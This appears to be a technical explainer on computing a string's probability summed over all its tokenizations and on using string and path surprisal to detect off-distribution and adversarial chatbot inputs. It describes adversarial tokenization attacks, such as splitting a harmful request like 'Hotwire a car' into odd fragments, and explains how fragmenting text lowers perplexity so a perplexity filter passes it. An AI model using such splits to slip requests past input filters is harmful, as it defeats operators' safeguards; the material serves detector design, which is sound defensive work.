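# Detecting off-distribution and adversarial inputs from a string's total probability over all its tokenizations

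## What is the probability of a string, and why does a language model not report it directly?

Given the start of a passage, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Multiplying the probabilities of the pieces that actually appear gives a score for the whole passage. An ordinary English sentence scores far higher than a run of random characters of the same length. The score therefore seems useful to people who run chatbots and want to detect inputs that resemble little in the model's training text (off-distribution inputs) and inputs built to make the model misbehave (adversarial inputs), some of which are gibberish to a human reader.

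A language model works on tokens, which are chunks of text, and the same text can be split into tokens in an enormous number of ways. Each split has its own probability, and the probability of the text is the sum over all of them. The software that runs language models ordinarily computes only one term of that sum. It is not obvious whether the full sum would be better than the one term for detecting off-distribution and adversarial inputs, partly because the full sum takes a lot of computation.

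### Tokens and the canonical tokenization

A token may be a whole common word, a fragment of a word or a single byte. Each model has a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary, in which every token has an ID number. Most current models get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding, a 1994 compression algorithm that *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted to text. The algorithm starts with single characters, counts all adjacent pairs in a corpus, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the desired size. The tokenizer then splits new text by applying the merges in the order they were learned.

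Sennrich and colleagues show this with a dictionary of four words: low, lowest, newer and wider. With a dot for the end of a word, the algorithm learns to merge r with the dot, then l with o, then lo with w, then e with "r·". The word "lower" is not in the dictionary, but the merges apply to it all the same:

- l o w e r ·
- l o w e r·
- lo w e r·
- low e r·
- low er·

No further merge applies, so the result is two tokens, "low" and "er·". The tokenizers that *Broken Tokens?* (2025) describes begin with bytes instead of characters and do not merge across spaces, but otherwise work the same way. The procedure involves no randomness, so a given text always yields the same sequence of tokens, called its canonical tokenization.

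Decoding joins the tokens back together wherever the text was split, so a text also has other, non-canonical tokenizations. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists some for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. GPT-2's tokenizer encodes "thanks" as one token, but the three tokens "tha", "n" and "ks" decode to the same word. The canonical tokenization can also differ from the one a person would guess. GPT-2 splits "Thing" into "T" and "hing", although "Th" and "ing" are both in its vocabulary.

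### One path and all paths

Write t for a tokenization of the string x, with tokens t₁ to tₙ. At each step the model gives a probability to the next token in view of all the tokens before it. The path probability is the product:

P(t) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The string probability, also known as the marginal probability, adds up the path probabilities of every tokenization of x:

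P(x) = Σ P(t), over all t that decode to x

*Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the vocabulary is {a, ab, b, c, ca, cab} and the string "cab" has four tokenizations. The probabilities below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Tokenization | Next-token probabilities | Path probability |
|---|---|---|
| cab | 0.020 | 0.0200 |
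| ca / b | 0.005 × 0.30 | 0.0015 |
| c / ab | 0.010 × 0.10 | 0.0010 |
| c / a / b | 0.010 × 0.20 × 0.25 | 0.0005 |
| All four | | 0.0230 |

Scoring only the canonical path, here the single token cab, gives 0.0200 and misses 13% of the total. The missing share is usually much smaller in real models.

Non-canonical paths get some probability even though the training data contain only canonical ones. Vieira, Liu and colleagues attribute this to the softmax, the last step of the computation, which turns raw scores into probabilities and never outputs an exact zero. Every token sequence therefore gets some probability, however small. As a result, the canonical path probabilities of all possible texts can sum to less than one, so strictly speaking they do not form a probability distribution over texts.

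Cao and Rimell (2021) point out in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations* that a neural language model scores token sequences, never the document itself. The usual practice is to use the probability of the canonical tokenization as the document's probability, which ignores the document's other tokenizations. This is common largely because the model can compute the canonical tokenization's probability in a single pass.

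### Counting the paths

Listing every tokenization soon becomes impractical for strings longer than "cab", but a graph can represent them all. In this graph, called a tokenization lattice, the nodes are positions in the string and the edges are tokens. The string "cab" has positions 0 to 3. The token c leads from 0 to 1, a from 1 to 2, b from 2 to 3, ca from 0 to 2, ab from 1 to 3, and cab from 0 to 3. Each path from the first node to the last is one tokenization. *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (2025) builds the lattice by combining an automaton that accepts only the given string with a transducer that maps character sequences to tokens.

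Counting the routes takes no listing. Let N(i) be the number of ways to reach position i, with N(0) = 1. Each later count is the sum of the counts at the nodes from which an edge arrives:

- N(1) = N(0) = 1
- N(2) = N(1) + N(0) = 2
- N(3) = N(2) + N(1) + N(0) = 4

This is dynamic programming, which solves each small problem once and reuses the answer. The work grows only linearly with the number of edges, as *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (Geh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) notes for its version of the graph. The number of tokenizations, however, grows exponentially with the length of the text. "Hello, world" has 78 tokenizations under GPT-2's vocabulary, according to *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues, 2024). The one-paragraph abstract of the paper by Geh and colleagues has more than 10^267 under Llama 2's vocabulary.

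*Neural Lattice Language Models* (Buckman and Neubig, 2018) runs the same recursion with probabilities in place of counts, for models that fit the lattice. The probability of reaching a node is a sum over the edges that enter it, so if no node has more than D such edges, the computation takes time proportional to D times the length of the string. The simplest case is a tokenizer that gives each token a fixed score wherever it occurs, like the one Cao and Rimell use. Its total over all tokenizations can be computed exactly.

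The lattice shortcut that quickly counts 10^267 paths does not sum their probabilities under an ordinary language model, because the model's next-token probabilities depend on how the preceding text was tokenized. In the table, the final b can follow ca or c / a. Both spell the same two letters and reach position 2, but the probability of b is 0.30 after the first and 0.25 after the second. The lattice merges these two histories, so it cannot keep both probabilities. Geh and colleagues proved that computing the exact sum is computationally hard in general.

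### Complete strings and beginnings

The formulas so far don't specify whether the text ends after x, which models represent with a special end-of-sequence event. *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026) defines the probability of a complete string to include a final factor, the probability of ending there. The prefix probability is the probability that a text begins with x, whatever comes after. For "The", the prefix probability is much higher than the complete-string probability, because many texts begin with that word but very few consist of it alone.

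Computing the prefix probability of x means summing over more than the tokenizations of x, because the last token may run past the end of x. Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues define the covering, or cover, of x as all token sequences that decode to text beginning with x but would not without their last token. In the toy vocabulary, "ca" has two tokenizations, ca and c / a, and its cover also contains cab and c / ab. With the numbers from the table, the probabilities of these four sequences add up to 0.005 + 0.002 + 0.020 + 0.001 = 0.028. Most of that comes from cab, which is not a tokenization of "ca".

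The difference is large with real vocabularies. For GPT-2, the cover of "Hello, worl" has 36,608 members, and the one that completes the word "world" has about 98% of the probability. The canonical tokenization of the unfinished string ends in a separate "l", and its most likely continuation gives "Hello, worlwide". A trailing space can cause a similar problem. After "In the kingdom of the blind, the", GPT-2 gives a probability of 0.98 to the token " one", which includes the leading space. If the prompt already ends in that space, the token "one" without it gets a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷.

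Chirkova et al. and Geh et al. sum over exact tokenizations only and leave out the end factor, and the table does the same. Read literally, this sum is the probability that a text begins with x and has a token boundary where x ends. Leaving out the end factor is reasonable for a prompt, because a reply will follow it, but figures from different papers may refer to slightly different events.

### Bits, perplexity and bits per byte

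The probabilities of long texts are inconveniently small, so researchers work with logarithms. The surprisal of an event with probability p is −log₂ p, in bits. An event with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. Multiplying probabilities corresponds to adding surprisals. The string surprisal of "cab" in the table is −log₂ 0.0230, or 5.44 bits, against 5.64 bits along the canonical path. The string surprisal never exceeds the canonical path's, because the string's probability is a sum that includes the canonical path's probability.

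Perplexity, the most common score in practice, is two to the power of the average number of bits per token along one path. A perplexity of 50 means that the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a draw from 50 equally likely options. Because perplexity is based on an average per token, it depends on how many tokens the path has. The canonical path for "cab" has one token and a total of 5.64 bits, so its perplexity is 50. The path c / a / b has three tokens and a total of 10.97 bits, so its perplexity is only 12.6, which makes it look more normal than the canonical path even though it is one fortieth as probable.

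Bits per byte removes this effect by dividing the surprisal by the length of the text in bytes. Both paths are now divided by three, and the canonical path correctly scores lower, at 1.88 bits per byte compared with 3.66 for the other. Many programs report average loss per token in natural-log units. *Byte Language Models* (2026) converts this to bits per byte by dividing by ln 2, multiplying by the number of tokens and dividing by the number of bytes. Chirkova and colleagues divide by characters instead of bytes, and Cao and Rimell compute perplexity per whitespace-separated word.

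*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) presents bits per byte as a tokenization-agnostic measure, and many papers repeat this. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, show that this claim fails when comparing tokenizers. Bits per byte is tokens per byte times bits per token. A larger vocabulary lowers tokens per byte and raises bits per token, and the two effects do not cancel. They tested models that spread their probability evenly over the vocabulary. On English web text, the score was best at a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens, and two released tokenizers with equal vocabularies of 200,000 tokens differed by 0.88 bits per byte. Most of this objection does not apply to a detector, which compares inputs under one model with one tokenizer. But a threshold in bits per byte that suits one model may be unsuitable for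 another.

### What a detector is

A detector flags every input whose score exceeds a threshold. The false positive rate is the share of normal inputs that it flags, and the true positive rate is the share of unusual inputs that it flags. A lower threshold flags more of both. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate over all thresholds, and the AUROC is the area under that curve. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) describes the AUROC as the probability that a random unusual input scores higher than a random normal one, with ties counting as one half. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect separation yields 1.

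Suppose four normal texts score 1.0, 1.2, 1.9 and 2.4 bits per byte and two unusual ones score 2.1 and 3.5. The unusual text scores higher in seven of the eight possible pairs of one normal and one unusual text, so the AUROC is 0.875.

A detector with a high AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, cautioned that AUROC is not ideal when one class is much rarer than the other, and attacks are presumably rare in ordinary traffic. If 1,000 of a million inputs are attacks, a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% flags 900 attacks and 9,990 harmless inputs, so about eleven out of twelve alarms are false. The false positive rate at the chosen threshold therefore often matters more to an operator than the AUROC.

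### Text or token IDs

An attacker who can submit token IDs directly can choose the tokenization, but one who can submit only text cannot, because the server runs the tokenizer and the model always receives the canonical path. vLLM's *LLM Inputs* documents both input formats for an open-source program that runs models. OpenAI's *Create completion* does the same for an interface to three older models. That interface can also return the log probability of each token along one path, but its response has no field for P(x).

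A sender with text access controls only the string x. The tokenizer then determines the tokenization t, so anything strange about the input must be in its characters. A sender with token-ID access also controls t, and can submit an everyday sentence using a tokenization that the tokenizer would never produce. This doesn't change the sentence's string surprisal, which is computed from the total probability of all its tokenizations.

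## Which score would reveal an unusual token path?

String surprisal cannot flag an everyday sentence with an unusual tokenization, so a detector needs a different score. The probability of any token sequence is the probability of its text multiplied by the probability of that tokenization given the text, and the second factor can serve as the score.

### One probability, two factors

Suppose a model generates the tokens t, which decode to the string x. Decoding involves no chance, so the probability of getting both these tokens and this text is simply P(t). The product rule takes the text first and the split second:

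P(t) = P(x) × P(t | x)

The last factor is the share of the string's total probability that lies on this path, and the shares of all the string's tokenizations add up to one. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

−log₂ P(t) = −log₂ P(x) − log₂ P(t | x)

The total bits along a path equal the string surprisal plus the path surprisal. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob, 2026) uses the same factorization and takes its logarithm in a proof about training. The consequences for detectors below are derived from the formula rather than reported in that paper, except where the text credits a source.

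The string "cab" shows how the two parts behave. Its four tokenizations have a new set of invented probabilities, which add up to P(x) = 0.0110.

| Tokenization | Path probability | Total path bits | String surprisal | Path surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cab | 0.0100 | 6.64 | 6.51 | 0.14 |
| ca / b | 0.0006 | 10.70 | 6.51 | 4.20 |
| c / ab | 0.0003 | 11.70 | 6.51 | 5.20 |
| c / a / b | 0.0001 | 13.29 | 6.51 | 6.78 |

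(Some rows are off by 0.01 because of rounding.) The string surprisal is 6.51 bits in every row, so it can flag an unusual text but not an unusual tokenization of that text. Computing the sum exactly would not change this. If a test set contained every text twice, once with its canonical tokenization and once with another, string surprisal would give both copies the same score and its AUROC would be exactly 0.5.

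The path surprisal differs between rows, but it still depends on P(x), because P(t | x) = P(t) / P(x). For c / a / b, this is 0.0001 / 0.0110, or 0.9%. Chirkova and colleagues note that anyone who knew the true P(t | x) for a single path could divide P(t) by it to get P(x). An exact path surprisal is therefore as hard to compute as the exact sum.

### Which attacks belong to which factor

Wolf and colleagues use the factorization to classify attacks. Their example is the request "Hotwire a car", which the tokenizer splits into four tokens. One altered version puts the request between runs of punctuation marks. The resulting string is unusual but has its canonical tokenization, so the change appears in P(x). They call this kind of attack semantic and count most known attacks as semantic. The other version, an adversarial tokenization, keeps the original characters but splits them into small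 fragments such as "H", "ot" and "w". This leaves P(x) unchanged, so the attack appears only in P(t | x).

Wolf and colleagues describe the two kinds of attack as moving the input off the "support" of one factor or the other. Literally, that means to a probability of zero, which a softmax never outputs, so "into a region of low probability" is a safer reading. The scheme identifies which factor could change, but not by how much. For example, a manipulative request in fluent prose is also a semantic attack, but its P(x) may be ordinary. A sender with token-ID access can alter both the text and its split into tokens, in which case the two surprisals add.

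Path surprisal has an advantage as a score: for normal inputs it should be close to zero. The reason lies in training. Wolf and colleagues prove that the average training loss has three parts:

- the average string surprisal
- the randomness of the tokenizer, measured as entropy
- the mismatch between the tokenizer's choice of paths and the model's

An ordinary tokenizer is deterministic, so the second part is zero and the third is the average path surprisal of the canonical tokenization. Training lowers this surprisal, along with the rest of the loss, by concentrating each string's probability on its canonical path.

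This would not hold for a model whose developers randomized the tokenization during training. BPE-dropout, for example, skips some merges at random so that the model trains on several splits of the same word. An ideal model trained this way would reproduce the tokenizer's own distribution over paths. If the four tokenizations of "cab" appeared equally often in training, the model would give each a share of one quarter. All four would then have a path surprisal of 2 bits, and the score could not distinguish them.

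At the other extreme, Vieira and colleagues modify models so that non-canonical sequences get a probability of exactly zero. The path surprisal is then zero for the canonical tokenization and infinite for every other, so a detector might as well use a round-trip check, which decodes the tokens, encodes the text again and compares the result with the original tokens.

Ordinary models fall in between, and the score is graded. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, by Geh and colleagues, gives an example from Google's Gemma model. The word "tongueless", preceded by a space, has the canonical tokenization "tong", "uel", "ess", which holds a 0.474 share of the string's total probability. The split into "tongue" and "less" holds 0.518. Their path surprisals are 1.08 and 0.95 bits, so the non-canonical path is less surprising. A round-trip check would flag that path, but a path-surprisal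 detector would not. Which result is preferable depends on whether the operator wants to detect tokens that differ from the tokenizer's output or tokens that are an improbable split under the model.

### A lower bound from two forward passes

A detector does not need the full sum to show that a path is unlikely. Write t\* for the canonical tokenization. Its path probability is one term of P(x), and no term is negative, so P(x) is at least P(t\*). Putting P(t\*) in place of P(x) gives a lower bound on the path surprisal:

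path surprisal of t ≥ log₂ P(t\*) − log₂ P(t)

This bound follows from the definitions. To compute it, the operator decodes the received tokens, encodes the text again, runs the model once on each sequence, and subtracts the re-encoded sequence's total surprisal from the received sequence's. For c / a / b the result is 13.29 − 6.64, or 6.64 bits when computed from unrounded values, and the true value is 6.78. The bound always falls short by exactly the path surprisal of the canonical tokenization, which is 0.14 bits for cab.

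The bound is therefore tight when the canonical path holds nearly all of the string's probability, which *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* and Geh and colleagues both found is usually the case. When it doesn't, the bound is poor. For example, Geh and colleagues report that the canonical split of "Hypnopaturist" into "Hyp", "nop", "atu", "rist" has only 0.0004 of the string's probability, while "Hyp", "no", "patu", "rist" has 0.9948. If the input uses the second split, the subtraction gives about −11.3 bits, which is a valid lower bound but uninformative, because surprisal is never negative.

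A small change makes better use of the same two passes. If t and t\* differ, both are terms of the sum, and P(x) is at least P(t) + P(t\*). The bound becomes

path surprisal of t ≥ log₂ (1 + P(t\*) / P(t))

and can no longer be negative. For "tongue" and "less" it gives 0.94 bits, close to the true 0.95, where plain subtraction gives −0.13. For a path that is far less likely than the canonical one, the two versions hardly differ (6.66 and 6.64 bits for c / a / b).

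The comparison is useful because it cancels out the surprisal of the text itself. Suppose a long prompt has a surprisal of 5,000 bits along its canonical path, and someone splits a single word oddly, which adds 20 bits. Normal prompts of that length can easily differ by hundreds of bits, so a threshold on the total would miss the change. Subtracting the canonical path's surprisal removes the 5,000 bits and leaves the 20. A canonical input scores exactly zero under this test, however odd its content, so false alarms can come only from harmless inputs that have a non-canonical path.

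Both passes must use the same preceding context, such as the system prompt and earlier turns, because the probability of a split depends on what came before. Cao and Rimell measured this dependence by sampling many tokenizations of each document and looking at words that occur more than once. In news articles outside the training set, the average loss was 4.19 on a word's first occurrence, 2.59 on a later occurrence with the same split as before, and 16.69 on a later occurrence when all earlier ones had a different split. The words are the same in the last two cases, so the difference must come almost entirely from the path. Path surprisal therefore doesn't seem to simply grow with the number of odd splits, because repeating a word in the same fragments lowers its surprisal, while changing its split each time keeps it high.

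### How an average per token hides a fragmented path

Most detectors start from perplexity, which makes c / a / b look more normal than cab, and the effect can be much larger in a longer text. In an invented example, the canonical tokenization of a 100-byte text has 25 tokens and a total surprisal of 250 bits, and splitting the text into single bytes raises the total to 400 bits.

| | Canonical path | Fragmented path |
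|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 25 | 100 |
| Total path bits | 250 | 400 |
| Bits per token | 10 | 4 |
| Perplexity | 1,024 | 16 |
| Bits per byte | 2.5 | 4 |

The fragmented path is 2¹⁵⁰ times less probable, but its perplexity is 64 times lower, so a detector that flags high perplexity would be more likely to pass it than the original. A fourfold increase in the number of tokens is plausible, since Wolf and colleagues train their models on random retokenizations with 3.62 times as many tokens as the originals.

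Perplexity falls whenever the extra tokens add fewer bits each than the original average per token. In the example, 75 extra tokens add 150 bits, or 2 bits each, while the original average was 10. The fragmented path would need 1,000 bits in total to match the canonical path's perplexity.

Splitting a word into more tokens tends to add little surprise, because the later pieces are easy to guess from the first. *Ask a Local* (Creo, Cerezo-Costas and colleagues, 2025) addresses this effect in comparing the perplexities of models with different tokenizers to find false statements in generated text. One tokenizer might keep "Word" whole while another splits it into "Wo" and "rd". Most of the surprise falls on "Wo", and "rd" is then easy to predict, so an average over tokens would favor the models that split words more finely. The paper instead uses the highest perplexity among a word's tokens,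 so the easy pieces don't lower the word's score. A detector that did the same still could not tell a surprising word from a surprising split.

The extreme case is a model like those that Schaeffer and Koyejo tested, with its probability spread evenly over the vocabulary. If the vocabulary has V tokens, each token in a text contributes log₂ V bits, so the average per token is always log₂ V and the perplexity is V. Cutting a text into ten times as many pieces makes it far less probable under this model but does not change its perplexity.

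For the 100-byte text, bits per byte correctly rises from 2.5 to 4 when the text is fragmented, but this score still adds the two surprisals together. A 100-byte piece of gibberish with a surprisal of 400 bits along its canonical path also scores 4 bits per byte. That may be fine for an operator who wants to detect both, but telling them apart requires the two-pass comparison, which gives 150 bits for the fragmented sentence and zero for the gibberish.

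### When the input arrives as text

When input is sent as text, the model always receives the canonical path, so both passes would score the same sequence and the difference would be zero. Path surprisal can still be above zero, but detecting this requires an estimate of P(x) that includes other paths.

A high value would mean that the model gives most of the string's probability to splits other than the one its own tokenizer produced. The value depends only on the characters, and a high one often has a harmless cause. The canonical tokenization of "Hypnopaturist" has a path surprisal of 11.3 bits without any tampering. Chirkova and colleagues estimated the probability of the canonical split under GPT-2 for each word of Wikipedia articles. It was above 0.999 (less than 0.0015 bits) for 90% of the words and below 0.5 (more than 1 bit) for 0.7%, including "temnospondyls", "brevirostrine" and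 "semiaquatic". A harmless article on extinct amphibians would contain several such words and score higher than a weather report.

The same quantity limits what the full sum can add when inputs arrive as text. The standard score is the total bits along the canonical path. Rearranging the formula gives

string surprisal = canonical path bits − canonical path surprisal

so replacing the standard score with the string surprisal subtracts the path surprisal of the canonical tokenization and does nothing else. The correction can only lower a score. It improves a detector if it lowers the scores of normal texts more than those of unusual ones, for instance by removing some of the penalty on rare technical terms. If gibberish loses more bits than normal text does, the exact string probability separates the two less well than the canonical path did, and the operator would do better to keep the canonical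 path surprisal as a second score of its own.

The correction must also be large enough to change how texts rank. Suppose two texts of equal length score 400 and 390 bits along their canonical paths. The correction reverses their order only if the first text's canonical path surprisal is more than 10 bits above the second's. That requires at least one word like "Hypnopaturist" or many like "tongueless".

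## Can the sum be computed exactly, and what does it cost?

The time needed to add up all the path probabilities depends on how many earlier tokens affect each prediction. If only the previous token matters, the exact sum takes little more work than counting the paths. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, every earlier token can matter, so the exact sum is feasible only for short strings. Several recent methods compute "exact" probabilities for long texts with almost no extra computation by leaving out the non-canonical paths, which a detector of unusual splits would need.

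### Models that look back a fixed number of tokens

The simplest lattice has one node for each position in the string. In a bigram model, where a token's probability depends only on the token before it, a node must also record the last token. Let F(i, t) be the total probability of all paths that cover the first i characters and end with the token t. For a token at the start of the string, F is just the token's own probability. For a token t that runs from position j to position i,

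F(i, t) = Σ F(j, s) × P(t | s), over all tokens s that end at position j

The total for a string of n characters is the sum of F(n, t) over all tokens t that end at position n. Geh and colleagues mention that a modified lattice also makes it easy to find the most likely tokenization under a bigram model. The recurrence is the same, except that it takes a maximum instead of a sum.

The invented probabilities that gave "cab" a total of 0.0230 can serve as a bigram model:

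- F(1, c) = 0.010
- F(2, ca) = 0.005
- F(2, a) = 0.010 × 0.20 = 0.002
- F(3, cab) = 0.020
- F(3, ab) = 0.010 × 0.10 = 0.001
- F(3, b) = 0.005 × 0.30 + 0.002 × 0.25 = 0.002

The last three values add up to 0.0230, as before. Now add another c to the string, and let its probability be 0.10 after cab, 0.20 after ab and 0.30 after b. Then

F(4, c) = 0.020 × 0.10 + 0.001 × 0.20 + 0.002 × 0.30 = 0.0028

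The string "cabc" has four tokenizations, but this line has only three terms, because F(3, b) already combines ca / b with c / a / b. In longer strings, each node combines a huge number of paths. If the longest token has M characters, at most M tokens can end at a given position, and each has at most M possible predecessors. A string of n characters therefore needs at most n × M² multiplications. If the model conditions on the last k tokens, each node has to record them, and the limit rises to n × M^(k+1).

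The recurrence fails for a transformer at the step from "cab" to "cabc". The model's probability for the final c might be 0.40 after ca / b and 0.10 after c / a / b, although both paths end in b. The two paths then contribute 0.0015 × 0.40 + 0.0005 × 0.10 = 0.00065, which can't be calculated from their combined probability of 0.002 alone. The program therefore has to track every path separately. Each node would have to record its whole history, so there would be as many nodes as partial paths.

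### Why no fast method works for every model

Geh and colleagues proved two theorems that make a fast general method for computing the sum very unlikely. The first is that deciding whether a string has any tokenization with a probability above a given threshold is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed tokenization, but a fast way of finding one would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems that most computer scientists consider intractable. The second is that computing the sum over all tokenizations is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to any such problem.

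Both proofs start from 3-SAT, a standard puzzle in logic. It consists of n variables that can be true or false and K clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the task is to find values that make every clause true. The proofs turn the puzzle into a string and a language model:

- The string consists of "abc" repeated n times, followed by "d" repeated K times. The vocabulary is {a, bc, ab, c, d}.
- Each "abc" can be split only as a / bc or as ab / c. The first split stands for "true" and the second for "false", so each of the 2ⁿ tokenizations represents one way of assigning values to the variables.
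- Either split of an "abc" has the same probability, 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405.
- Each "d" stands for a clause. Its probability is high if the earlier splits make that clause true and low if they don't.

In the counting proof, "high" is nearly one and "low" is nearly zero. Each tokenization that solves the puzzle then has a probability of almost 0.405ⁿ, and all the others together add almost nothing to P(x). Dividing P(x) by 0.405ⁿ and rounding gives the number of solutions. For example, with two variables and the single clause "p or q", the string is "abcabcd". Three of its four tokenizations make the clause true, so P(x) is slightly less than 3 × 0.405². An algorithm that could quickly compute P(x) for any model could therefore count the solutions of any 3-SAT puzzle.

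The theorems are about computing the sum for any model, and Geh and colleagues allow that model to have any next-token probabilities except exactly zero or one. The model in the proof uses how each "abc" was split to evaluate a logical clause, so it is very different from a model trained on ordinary text. The model is also part of the problem's input, so the theorems don't rule out an efficient algorithm for one particular trained model. They also don't show that an attacker who controls only the string could make that string's probability hard to compute.

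The theorems also allow the canonical path to be a good approximation. If it holds 99.9% of a string's probability, a single pass through the model gives the sum to within 0.1%. But it is hard to know that the remaining paths hold so little.

The construction also implies that a fast estimator with an accuracy guarantee for all models is about as unlikely as a fast exact algorithm, although Geh and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. P(x) is far smaller for a puzzle with no solution than for a puzzle with one, so even an estimate within a factor of two would show whether a solution exists. Any practical method therefore has to rely on how trained models distribute their probability.

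### Listing the paths of short strings

For a short string, a program can list all the tokenizations and score each one. The word "Tokens" has only 52 under Llama 2's vocabulary. Geh and colleagues computed the true sum for some short strings, including an example from a set of science questions, and used it to check their estimates. But the number of tokenizations multiplies with each added word, so a string of ten words with 52 tokenizations each has about 1.4 × 10¹⁷. Scoring a million of them per second would take about 4,600 years.

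A program can skip much of this work if it only needs the most likely path. Geh and colleagues used a branch-and-bound search, which starts with the canonical path as the best so far. It builds other paths token by token, multiplying the token probabilities as it goes. Since no factor is greater than one, the product can never rise, so the search can abandon a partial path as soon as its probability falls below that of the best complete path. After one hour, it stops and returns the best path it has found.

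They ran the search with models of three different architectures, on a sentence they lengthened word by word. The running time grew exponentially with the number of characters. The search returned the canonical path every time, but that path is proven to be the most likely only where the search finished within the hour.

Branch-and-bound is less helpful for computing the sum than for finding the most likely tokenization. An exact sum must include even the paths that cannot be the most likely, because each can still add to the total, and a very large number of improbable paths could matter together.

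### Covers and exact conversion to characters

Related work aims to turn a model over tokens into one over characters or bytes, which requires the probability that a text begins with a given string. Infinitely many token sequences decode to texts that begin with the string, but each starts with exactly one member of a finite set of token sequences called the string's cover. Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues proved that summing the path probabilities over the cover gives the exact prefix probability. The proof requires every token to add at least one character, as in byte-pair encoding. Tokens that decode to nothing would allow infinitely many sequences for the same string.

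The cover of "Hello, worl" has tens of thousands of members, mainly because the last token can be any token that starts with the remaining characters. After "Hello" and the comma, it can be " world", " worldwide" or " worldview". After "Hello", the comma and " wor", it can be any token that starts with "l".

The probability of the next character is the ratio of two such sums. In the toy vocabulary, the cover of "c" consists of c, ca and cab, which total 0.010 + 0.005 + 0.020 = 0.035. The cover of "ca" totals 0.028, so "a" follows "c" with probability 0.028 / 0.035 = 0.80. The cover of "cab" totals 0.023, so "b" follows "ca" with probability 0.023 / 0.028 = 0.82. Feeding the model the single token ca and reading off the probability of b would give only 0.30, because this ignores the possibility that the text contains the token cab.

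The algorithm of Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues lists a cover by going through the string one character at a time. It keeps each sequence that already extends over the new character and matches it. If a sequence ends just before that character, the algorithm tries every token in the vocabulary as its continuation. The work is proportional to the vocabulary size times the cover size, and the cover can grow exponentially. Their example is a vocabulary with only the tokens a and aa, where they put the growth at 2ᴺ for a string of N letters. The number of tokenizations actually follows the Fibonacci sequence and grows by a factor of about 1.618 per letter. This is still exponential, and a string of a hundred a's has 5.7 × 10²⁰ tokenizations. For practical use, they keep only the most likely members of the cover, so the result is an approximation.

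*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimated the cost for real text using 10,000 random 100-character passages from the training data of OLMo 2, an open model. An ordinary pass through the model processes an average of 23.5 tokens per passage, while the full cover would require 2.12 × 10³⁰ tokens.

### Keeping only the canonical paths

The cover becomes far smaller without its non-canonical members. Phan, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles*, call a token sequence invalid if it fails a round-trip check. They assume that the model gives invalid sequences zero probability because these sequences never occur in the training data, though they acknowledge that the softmax keeps this from being literally true. They prove that setting these probabilities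 to zero and rescaling the rest brings the model closer to the true distribution of token sequences or leaves it equally close.

The assumption allows a quick search that starts from the end of the string. If the last token of a cover member starts at position i, the tokens before it must be the canonical tokenization of the first i characters, so there is only one candidate for them. For each possible i, the program tokenizes the text before it and uses the model to score all possible last tokens at once. This takes at most n × ℓ runs of the model, where n is the length of the string and ℓ is the length of the longest token. Each further byte then needs only a constant number of runs.

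In the toy example, suppose the canonical tokenizations of "ca" and "cab" are single tokens. The cover of "ca" then loses c / a and c / ab, and its total falls from 0.028 to 0.025. The cover of "cab" shrinks to a single path, and its total falls from 0.023 to 0.020.

A canonical-only sum is not enough if the developers randomized the tokenization during training, because a string then has several legitimate tokenizations. Phan and colleagues illustrate this with a model trained on strings of A's and B's, where the tokenizer merged AA into one token in only half of the training sequences. The true probability of an A after "BA" was 0.60, but the model predicted only 0.43 after the tokens B and A. Summing the probabilities of all the tokenizations that could occur in training gave (0.0415 + 0.0443) / (0.104 + 0.0415) = 0.59, which is nearly correct.

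Hayase and colleagues reduce the computation further with ByteSampler. Byte-pair encoding can determine the next token by looking only a limited distance ahead, so all the canonical paths in a cover share the same tokens until shortly before the end of the string, where they branch. ByteSampler removes invalid branches by checking pairs of adjacent tokens, because a sequence is valid under byte-pair encoding if and only if every such pair is valid. The number of tokens to process is at most the number in the canonical tokenization plus a constant that depends on the tokenizer.

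On the 100-character passages, ByteSampler needed an average of 24.24 tokens, 0.72 more than an ordinary pass. The method of Phan and colleagues needed 72.99, or 25.61 if it reused stored intermediate results. In a separate test with Llama 3.1 8B, using ByteSampler to handle the end of the prompt and then generating text as usual took 2.84 seconds, compared with 2.85 seconds for ordinary generation. Generating one byte at a time took 13.7 seconds, mainly because it queries the model once per byte instead of once per token.

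Most real tokenizers split the text into word-like chunks before applying the merges, a complication the theory leaves out, and where they split can depend on later characters. OLMo 2's tokenizer encodes two spaces on their own as one double-space token, so a sequence of just two single-space tokens is invalid. But if a zero follows the spaces, the canonical tokenization is two single-space tokens and the zero. The method of Phan and colleagues assumes that the beginning of a valid sequence is always valid itself, which is false here. ByteSampler keeps both tokenizations of the spaces until the following characters determine which is valid.

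Vieira, Liu and colleagues take another approach and define a new model that can produce only canonical sequences. Let Z be the total probability that the original model gives to all canonical sequences of any text. The new model divides the probability of each canonical sequence by Z and sets the rest to zero. For a complete text, including the event of ending there, its string probability is

P(x) = P(t\*) / Z

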